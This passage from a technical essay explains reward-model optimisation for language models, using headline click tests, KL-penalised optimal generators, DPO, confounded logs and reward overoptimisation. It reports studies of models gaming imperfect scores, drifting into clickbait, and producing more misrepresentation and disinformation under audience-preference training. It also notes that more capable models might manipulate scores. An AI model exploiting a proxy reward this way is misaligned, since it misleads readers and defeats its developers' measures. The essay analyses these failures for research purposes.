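The pairs make the task look easier than it is, because Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair from each test and left out tests with no significant difference. The last column covers tests of all kinds, and there even the best model picks the top headline less than half the time. Ye and colleagues got almost the same result on a different split of the archive, with 46.9 per cent for a fine-tuned Llama model. A linear regression on text embeddings, which represent each headline as a list of numbers, reached 46.3 per cent, and GPT-4 without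 training reached 37.9 per cent. Even a perfect model would miss some top headlines, because in a close test the headline with the most clicks often won by chance.

Both authors work for Sigmine, but they fixed the main comparison before running it and report that their own proposal, the binomial fit, did not clearly beat click shares. The difference was 0.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 2.0. Replacing the counts in the binomial fit with wins and losses lowered performance by 1.9 points, so the size of a win carries a little information.

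Training also corrected some of the untrained model's mistakes about readers. The untrained model tended to prefer headlines with a question mark, although these lost more often than their rivals. Training on clicks reversed that preference. Such training takes a fair amount of data. The click-share model was right on 77.8 per cent of pairs when trained on a quarter of the training tests, and on 84.5 per cent when trained on half.

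A reward model has to score texts unlike those it trained on, and Jung and An tested a mild version of this. For each of four features (a question mark, a digit, a quotation and the first person), they removed every training pair containing it, then tested the regression model on headlines that had it. None of the four changes in accuracy was distinguishable from zero, though the test could detect only drops of several points. Training only on pairs from before late June 2013 and testing on 2015 lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, partly because there was much less training data. Upworthy's writers wrote all of these headlines, so the results are weak evidence of how well a reward model would score the stranger texts that an optimised generator may produce.

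### The best generator for a given score

The KL penalty makes it possible to work out exactly where reward optimisation should end up. Take the log's distribution $\mu$ as the reference and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} + \beta\log Z$ into the objective gives

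$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) \;=\; \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the generator. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This distribution is that of the logged outputs, reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with each output's score.

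In the example, let the reward be the true CTR in percentage points and $\beta = 1$. The logged probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are multiplied by $e$, $e^2$, $e^3$ and $e^4$ and rescaled, which gives an average CTR of 3.08 per cent. The penalised reward is 2.55, compared with 2.38 for the even mixture. Other values of $\beta$ move the generator less or further:

| β | Share of A / B / C / D | Average CTR | KL from the log (nats) |
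|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 / 26 / 29 / 24% | 2.55% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 9 / 17 / 31 / 43% | 3.08% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 / 4 / 20 / 75% | 3.69% | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 / 0 / 4 / 96% | 3.96% | 2.12 |

Keeping the best of four draws also gives 3.08 per cent, at a slightly greater distance of 0.59 nats. No generator at the same distance from the log as $\pi^*$ can have a higher average reward, because $\pi^*$ maximises the penalised reward.

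The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the laboratory uses the binomial scores with $\beta = 1$, each output's bonus is its odds of a click. The average CTR is then only 2.5 per cent, almost the same as when each text in the log was weighted by its CTR. Bradley–Terry scores would give a larger move at the same $\beta$, and a larger one still if the tests had more views.

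### Whether optimisation has a ceiling too

If $\mu(y)$ is zero, so is $\pi^*(y)$, however high the score. The fifth headline, E, therefore gets zero probability, because no one at the firm would have written it. Reward optimisation can exceed both the demonstrators' average and the winners' average, but under a KL penalty it, like filtering, cannot do better than the best output the reference model can produce.

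This limit is a matter of degree for a language model that writes E once in a million drafts, as supposed earlier. Suppose E's true CTR is 6 per cent. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal generator writes E 0.003 per cent of the time. E overtakes D only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.17, and by then the generator relies heavily on the score being right about a text that nobody has tested. Training also has to draw E before it can reward it, as in the repeated rounds of imitation.

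Researchers have argued about this limit mainly in reasoning, where software can check answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

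An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each one per attempt, and a trained model always solves the first and never the second. The trained model scores 50 per cent at any $k$. The base model scores 5 per cent with one attempt and 99.9 per cent with 128.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the worked solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that coverage often shrank during training. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new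 ones. Imitating a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, as one would expect when the demonstrations come from a different model.

The derivation of $\pi^*$ complicates their conclusion. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model is right with probability $p$, the optimum is right with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p} \;\ge\; p$$

A generator that reached this optimum on every problem would do at least as well as its base model at every $k$. The loss of coverage must therefore come from how training works in practice, for example from limited sampling, shared weights that carry changes from one problem to another, or applying the trained generator to new problems. Xiong and colleagues' finding that outputs lose variety during training is consistent with this. So base models overtaking trained ones doesn't establish a limit on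 reward optimisation in general, and Yue and colleagues hope that longer training and better exploration will achieve more.

Much also depends on what counts as already present in the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on tests with $k$ of 128 or 1,024, which are practical to run. A solution with a one-in-a-million probability would look absent in such a test. If training made it common, one side could call this a new ability and the other a more efficient search.

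*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. It cites a 2025 method by Amani, Lotfi and colleagues that adaptively reveals parts of worked solutions, and *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which aims to take GRPO beyond "distribution sharpening", the reweighting of outputs a model already favours.

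A curriculum could help by making rewards frequent enough to learn from. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and the base model gets each right once in a thousand attempts. It then solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, which is too rare for training to work. Simpler problems that need only one of the steps would give a reward about once in a thousand attempts. If training on them raises the success rate on each step to one half, the model will solve the full problem a quarter of the time. The formula for $\pi^*$ treats each prompt separately, so it does not account for this gain from training on simpler problems. It is less clear whether headlines can be broken down in the same way, because readers click on a whole headline and no checker marks its parts.

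### Why a separate score could help at all

A reward model contains no information about readers beyond what is in its training data. Samples from the generator add none either, because the reward model scores them. It is therefore puzzling that training a reward model and then optimising against it often works better than training the generator directly on the same pairs.

The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}$ equals the reward plus a constant, $-\beta\log Z$, that is the same for every output. The constant cancels when two outputs are compared, so any generator implies a set of reward differences. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the optimum makes D 4.27 times and C 1.57 times as likely as in the log, and $\ln(4.27/1.57)$ is 1.0, the difference between their CTRs. DPO puts the reward differences into the Bradley–Terry loss and so fits the reward and the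 generator in one step.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the one-step and two-step methods reach the same generator under three ideal conditions: both methods find their exact optimum, the separate model can represent exactly the rewards that generators can imply, and the generator is flexible enough to represent the solution.

They then tested for a difference in practice by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise online posts using human preferences between pairs of summaries. One version used DPO on the human pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, drew 25 new summaries per post from the generator, and ran DPO again on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The starting model, the optimiser and its settings were the same for both. GPT-4o, judging the summaries, preferred the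 second version by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of human data. Adding the second stage to a model that had already finished DPO also improved it, without any new human judgements.

Longer training did not account for the second stage's advantage, since two passes of ordinary DPO still fell short. Having more posts to practise on did not account for it either, since nearly tripling the number for the second stage barely helped. The second stage also kept its advantage when all the training pairs came from a single model instead of many.

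Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a text is easier to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a good one reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that generates routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a modest number of comparisons can identify it, and the second stage only has to search for generators that do well by that rule. Direct training has to search among all generators, including many that fit the comparisons but follow no sensible rule.

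### Testing the explanation

If this is right, a small model should be able to judge well. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as ones the same size as the generator, and that larger ones did no better. Similarly, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that Jung and An trained on headline clicks was right on 83.2 per cent of pairs, only about four points below their 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would probably write much worse headlines than the larger one, but neither team compared how well small and large models write.

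If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the advantage of the second stage fell to about 1 per cent. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human summary. Judging by this metric requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it could write it out. The second stage brought no improvement in this test.

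Both results fit this explanation, but each has another possible one. A reward model can't learn to predict ROUGE-L well without the human summary for a new post, and optimising an inaccurate score wouldn't help, however easy or hard the writing is. Two-word summaries may leave too little room for one method to outperform the other.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges part of the argument more directly. It compares ordinary reward models, which compute a score with an extra layer, with the implicit rewards that DPO derives from a generator's probabilities. Implicit rewards usually predict preferences less well, even with the same model and training data, and do particularly badly when the wording changes. Swamy and colleagues had seen a similar gap and took it as a sign that a generator is harder to learn. The 2025 paper offers evidence against this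 explanation and traces the gap to how each type of reward model computes its score.

The second stage still has an advantage, but its cause is uncertain. A better-designed score might help even where writing is no harder than judging. If Swamy and colleagues' account is right, the second stage should help moderately with headlines and more with sales dialogues, because a 20-token headline is far longer than two words but needs less planning than a dialogue. If the other account is right, length would matter less than whether the generator words things differently from the log. Both methods in Swamy and colleagues' experiment also learn from losers, so it doesn't show how much a learned reward improves on imitating the winners.

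### When nobody randomised the log

Every method so far assumes that differences in clicks come from the headlines. But many firms have results for only one version of each text. Something else may then have influenced both the wording and the clicks, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose a publisher runs one headline per article and uses headlines like D mainly in summer, when its readers click half as often. In the log, D has a CTR of 2 per cent, level with B and below C. With $\beta = 1$, optimising a score that reproduces these rates gives a true average CTR of 2.55 per cent in normal months instead of 3.08. A smaller $\beta$ moves the generator towards always writing C, which gives a CTR of 3 per cent, so it never learns to favour D, which is better.

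Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, demonstrated such a bias using answers from the academic section of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where Monday posts get higher scores, apparently because more people are on the site. He added the phrase "Happy Monday!" to every Monday answer and trained models on the result. The imitation model used the word "Happy" in 13.7 per cent of its answers, close to the one in seven expected if posts were spread evenly over the week. A DPO model, trained to prefer higher-scoring answers, used it in 21.2 per cent, because the phrase was correlated with higher scores even though it had not caused them.

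Confounded records can still be useful. Loghmani turned the Upworthy archive into an ordinary log by keeping only one random variant from each test. He then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on this log to predict click rates and tested it on real comparisons. It scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a model trained on the full tests scored 0.82. The log had only about 26 per cent of the variants, so some of the gap comes from having less data.

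Tuning was the more awkward problem. Models trained on the ordinary log partly learned which months had high click rates. Loghmani could suppress this with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but a strength of 18,000 looked best on held-out records from the same log, while 50,000 was best for real comparisons. A firm without randomised tests could not have discovered this mismatch.

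When the firm knows the source of the bias, it can try to remove that bias from the reward. Loghmani simulated a sports site where a headline's result depended on its positive sentiment and on the team's popularity. In the harder version, popular teams tended to have more negative headlines. The effect of popularity slightly more than cancelled that of sentiment, so positive headlines appeared to do a little worse. Reinforcement learning on the raw results produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the 0.48 of plain imitation, and these headlines mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular ones, nearly twice as often. After he estimated the effect of popularity and removed it from the reward, sentiment rose to 0.85. Training directly on sentiment gave 0.92. The simulation recorded popularity and gave it a simple additive effect, but a real firm may have neither advantage.

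A different approach uses a small randomised dataset to correct a score learned from a larger, biased one. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, adapt a method from medical and economic statistics known as doubly robust estimation. In this notation, with $o$ for the measured outcome, they estimate a generator's value as

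$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\big(o - r(y)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the score that ordinary reward optimisation maximises. The second uses randomised records to measure how wrong that score is on the texts that the new generator favours. For a generator that always writes D, the biased score predicts 2 per cent. D appears in a tenth of the randomised records, so it gets a weight of 10. Its result there is 2 points higher than predicted, so the correction adds 2 points and the estimate is 4 per cent, which is the true rate. The estimate is right on average if either the score or the logged probabilities are right. But the correction requires overlap, and there would be no records of E to average.

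Lin and colleagues tested this on messages about the Hong Kong protests, whose readers had rated how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. To simulate severe bias, they reversed the sign of every rating used to train the score. A generator trained on that score alone got significantly worse, while the doubly robust version did not. A uniform reversal is much cruder than a seasonal trend. Also, GPT-4, rather than new readers, judged the outputs, and its agreement with people was about as low as people's agreement with each other.

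With the correct ratings, the simplest method did best in this experiment. It weighted the randomised outcomes by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ and used no learned score. Optimising the learned score alone did worse than plain imitation of the messages. The dataset was small and its ratings were hard to predict, so the score added more error than information. On a second task, writing less hateful comments, the outcomes were easier to predict, and the doubly robust method did better than both the score alone and imitation.

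## Why reward optimisation drifts from its training data

The learned score in the Hong Kong experiment was based on too little data. A score based on plenty of data can still mislead, because reward optimisation trains the generator to write more of whatever scores well, including texts unlike any that readers have tested. This movement towards outputs that are rare or absent in the score's training data is called *drift*.

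### How selection favours overrated outputs

An output's score is its true outcome plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$. It can score highly because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both, and choosing by score selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. If outcomes and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

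$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \bar r + (\hat r - \bar r)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average outcome. Suppose headlines have an average CTR of 1.5 per cent, and that true rates and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A headline with a predicted CTR of 3 per cent then has an expected true CTR of 2.25 per cent, so half of the predicted improvement is error. It is still a better choice than one predicted at 2 per cent, whose expected true CTR is 1.75. Errors of this kind make optimisation disappointing, but they can't make it harmful, because the expected outcome always rises with the score.

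The true outcome falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the outputs that the generator moves towards. This is likely, because the reward model was trained on many examples of common kinds of text and few or none of rare ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to ever longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps readers.

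A reward model will overrate some unfamiliar texts and underrate others. Training makes the underrated texts rarer, so those errors have little effect, but it makes the overrated texts common.

### A poor headline with a high score

The fifth headline, E, was brilliant in the earlier examples. Suppose instead that E is poor, with a true CTR of 0.5 per cent, and that the firm's writers would produce it once in a thousand drafts. Headlines A, B, C and D keep their old proportions. The reward model predicts their CTRs exactly, but it predicts 8 per cent for E. A test of four headlines has only a 0.4 per cent chance of including E, so the model has almost certainly extrapolated E's score from other articles.

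The table shows the optimal generator for this score under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

| β | Share of E | Predicted CTR | True CTR | KL from the log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 19% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 7.8% | 0.64% | 6.49 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the true CTR peaks at about 2.7 per cent near $\beta = 1.2$ and then falls while the predicted CTR keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*. At $\beta = 0.5$, the generator does far worse than one that imitates the whole log (2.0 per cent) or only the winners (2.54 per cent). Without E, the same setting gave 3.69 per cent. E starts out a hundred times rarer than D, but at this setting its predicted lead of 4 points multiplies its odds relative to D by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000.

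Imitating measured winners almost entirely avoids this error. E loses every real comparison except against another E, so about one winner in a million would be an E.

If the reward model instead underestimated headline E, predicting a CTR of 0.5 per cent when the true rate was 8 per cent, the generator would hardly ever write it. The publisher would miss out on that headline but still get a CTR of 3.69 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$.

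An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The score correctly ranks about 99.7 per cent of random pairs of different logged outputs, because so few pairs contain E, the output it gets wrong. But at $\beta = 0.5$, nearly every text the optimised generator produces is E.

The size of the error matters as well as the ranking. If the predicted CTR of E were 5 per cent instead of 8, the generator at $\beta = 0.5$ would write E about 5 per cent of the time and get a true CTR of 3.5 per cent. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking, so it gives the same result for both predictions. Keeping the highest-scoring of 32 drafts gives a true CTR of 3.86 per cent, because E rarely appears among them. With 1,000 drafts, E is among them 63 per cent of the time and the true CTR falls to 1.8 per cent.

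### Distance from the data is not the fault

A generator must move away from its data to improve on it. The generator that reached 3.69 per cent did so by raising D from 10 to 75 per cent of its output, which put it 1.4 nats from the log. Whether such a move helps depends on the learned reward's errors on the outputs the generator moves towards.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model to give lower scores to texts it might be overrating, then optimised a summarisation model against it with no KL penalty. The summarisation model moved far from the training data but matched or beat models trained by standard methods.

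Some errors in a learned reward do no harm, however far the generator moves from the training data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them perfectly. It also describes a 2025 finding by Khalaf and colleagues that the true outcome can follow four courses under selection by an imperfect score: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, or decline then improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the failure as a structural instability of training on any proxy. The first paper's more cautious view seems right, because the outcome depends on whether the error is largest for the outputs that training favours.

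*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model, trained with GRPO, that appears to have lost much of its accuracy while still very close to its starting model. Between steps 15 and 45, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The recorded KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.007 nats. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

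The fall in accuracy is convincing, but the recorded distance probably understates how far whole answers moved from the starting model. If the recorded divergences were between whole answers, the KL inequality in the section on imitation would allow a fall of only about eight points between those two steps, but accuracy fell by 17. Training software often records the divergence per token, in which case an answer of 300 tokens would be about two nats from the starting model. With so few questions, chance may also have exaggerated the fall.

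### Measuring the decline

Plotting a curve of overoptimisation requires the true outcomes of thousands of untested outputs at every stage of training. Instead of collecting these from people, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each smaller model and recorded how the gold score changed.

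The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting generator, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is half what it would be if the initial slope $a$ had continued. It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at $e$ times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

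Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The second can't hold for very small moves because its slope is infinite at zero. However, the best-of-$n$ formula, which they settled on using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the gap between predicted and gold scores to ordinary noise, which reduces $a$. It attributes most of the eventual decline in gold scores to errors outside the training data, which show up in $b$. As reward models grew, $b$ fell smoothly. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, even the larger reward models did little better than chance.

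A larger generator did not exploit the score more. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between predicted and gold scores. The larger one gained less because its gold score was higher at the start. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that much more capable models might manipulate the score in ways that theirs could not.

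Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to overoptimise. The reverse was true in the example with E, which assumes a perfect optimiser. Real training also increases KL divergence through changes that affect neither the true outcome nor the score.

### How much data a larger move needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a laboratory has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats, the expected gain in true reward is at most

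$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from a simple count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and no policy can expect to gain more than the best of the suitable ones would give. Beyond that point, the data give no basis for choosing between texts, and a larger move only adds risk.

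Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. With $p = 1$, 1,000 comparisons support a gain of up to $3.9\sigma$, and 100,000 support up to $4.9\sigma$, about a quarter more. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of movement.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. Real reward models use comparisons of some texts to judge similar ones, which the theory doesn't account for. The good fit suggests that this generalisation doesn't change the overall shape, at least when the responses all come from one generator. A publisher with a much more varied log could see a different pattern.

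*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the square-root rule. It proves that the optimal gain in the optimised reward is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences, one in each direction, between the generators before and after training. In the four-output example at $\beta = 1$, both divergences are about 0.54, and the gain is 1.08 points. When rewards follow a bell curve, the exact formula reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the square root describes some reward distributions well but is not a general law. The paper also proves that the true reward falls further short of the ideal as the errors grow and as the KL penalty shrinks, as in the table for E.

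### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO still overoptimises, even though it has no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same margin between winner and loser. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

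With all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as the generator moved further from its starting point. With the weaker KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest and overoptimised almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

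As in the earlier example with C and A, DPO's loss lets probability move to untested texts. Suppose A beat B in one test and B beat A in another. The loss is then at its minimum if training has cut the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, even if the generator now writes an untested headline almost every time. Rafailov and colleagues show that such solutions can exist in general, because any set of pairs covers a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also trained a small network on one preferred and one rejected sequence. Both sequences became less probable during training, and much of the probability they lost went to sequences that were not in the data.

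Longer text accounts for only some of the drift. DPO tends to produce longer and longer summaries, but a version with a length penalty also overoptimised, possibly more. A laboratory also couldn't easily detect the decline from its training records, because for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a generator's own probabilities ranked winners above losers had little or no relation to how good its summaries were.

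### Errors with heavy tails

How bad overoptimisation can get depends on how often the score has very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the score have a heavy tail, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

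The trick is to write an absurdly overrated text very occasionally. Suppose that training raises the average score by 5 points solely through texts with an enormous score $s$. They need to make up a share of $5/s$ of the output. The KL cost depends on how rare such texts were to begin with:

| Score s | Share needed | KL with original probability 1/s² (heavy tail) | KL with original probability e⁻ˢ (light tail) |
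|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 nats | 4.80 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 nats | 4.97 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 nats | 5.00 nats |

When scores have a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average score shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the average score has risen by 5 points, but readers get almost no benefit because 99.95 per cent of the output is the same as before. A KL penalty can't prevent this because the generator has barely changed.

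If errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true outcome, and true outcomes have no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually brings arbitrarily large true gains. Output E breaks the last two conditions. The only error is on the worst output, so errors depend on the true outcome, and no output has a true CTR above 4 per cent, so the generator cannot make up for the error by finding something better. A predicted CTR can't exceed 100 per cent, which rules out heavy tails, but CTR still fell from 2.7 to 0.64 per cent. Scores on a Bradley–Terry scale have no such limit, so their errors could have heavy tails.

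Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Current reward models therefore seem safe from this failure. However, the tail of the scores is indirect evidence about the tail of the errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

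*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak version of the law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong version, where it does harm. It also finds that which version applies depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that outcome and error are independent. If the two jointly follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring outputs can keep getting better even though the score can no longer rank them against each other. With a certain heavy-tailed error that depends on the outcome, the expected outcome of the highest-scoring outputs falls to zero.

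### When the score is wrong about readers

In all of these cases the score disagrees with the outcome it is meant to predict. A firm can discover this by testing the generator's texts on live readers, where E would get 0.5 per cent. A separate failure occurs when the score predicts the outcome accurately but the outcome is a poor measure of what the firm wants. A live test would then confirm the supposed improvement. The gold-model experiments can't detect this second failure, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because they define the gold score as the truth.

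A study of headlines illustrates the first failure. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) presents a way to train generators on headline tests without encouraging clickbait. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an account of the same project, reports that standard fine-tuning on 23,437 tested headlines raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a talk on the work, identifies the standard method as DPO. The generator used clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often, repeated a few words in place of others, and stopped using rarer words.

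A modest preference among readers would be enough to raise use of the word from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. That rise multiplies the odds of the word by 110. At the optimum of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, this takes a score advantage of 0.47, which corresponds to winning 62 per cent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A generator trained to imitate the winners would use the word only about as often as the winners did.

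Whether "shocking" had stopped working is less certain. The word may well have won tests when it was rare, and the log can't show how readers would respond to a site that used it in almost every second headline. The score is therefore an extrapolation, but only new click tests could show how wrong it was.

To address this drift, the researchers add tested explanations to the generator's prompt. A language model reads small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes reasons for the difference, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge or a focus on a main character. The researchers keep an explanation only if it improves the generated headlines across the whole training set, then search for the best combination. They train the generator on the same pairs with these explanations included. The explanations influence which way the generator moves during DPO, within the limit on distance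 set by $\beta$.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38 per cent of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5 per cent of the time. Clickbait and exaggeration fell and vocabulary recovered, although the training did not penalise these problems directly. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all of these measures together. The benefit was largest when there was little data, which fits the idea that the explanations make up for limited records. The evaluators' stated preferences may not match clicks, however, because readers may click on headlines they dislike.

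### When the outcome itself is the wrong target

Suppose the reward model predicts clicks perfectly, but headline D attracts clicks by misleading people. 80 per cent of people who click on A, B or C read the article, compared with only 10 per cent of those who click on D. Views of the logged headlines then lead to a read 1.32 per cent of the time. Imitating the winners raises this to 1.50 per cent, because it favours C as well as D. Optimising the click score with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers it to 0.86 per cent. The optimised generator would still win a live test of clicks, by 3.69 per cent to 2.54 per cent.

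Imitation did better here only because it changed the generator less. It doesn't protect against a bad measure, since keeping only the winners raises the share of any trait that tends to win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests this with simulated audiences. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote product sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts about news stories. For each item a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them.

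El and Zou compared two training methods, neither of which used a learned reward. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that the majority of simulated people chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what those people thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked the new messages for problems, and the table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

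| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
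| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

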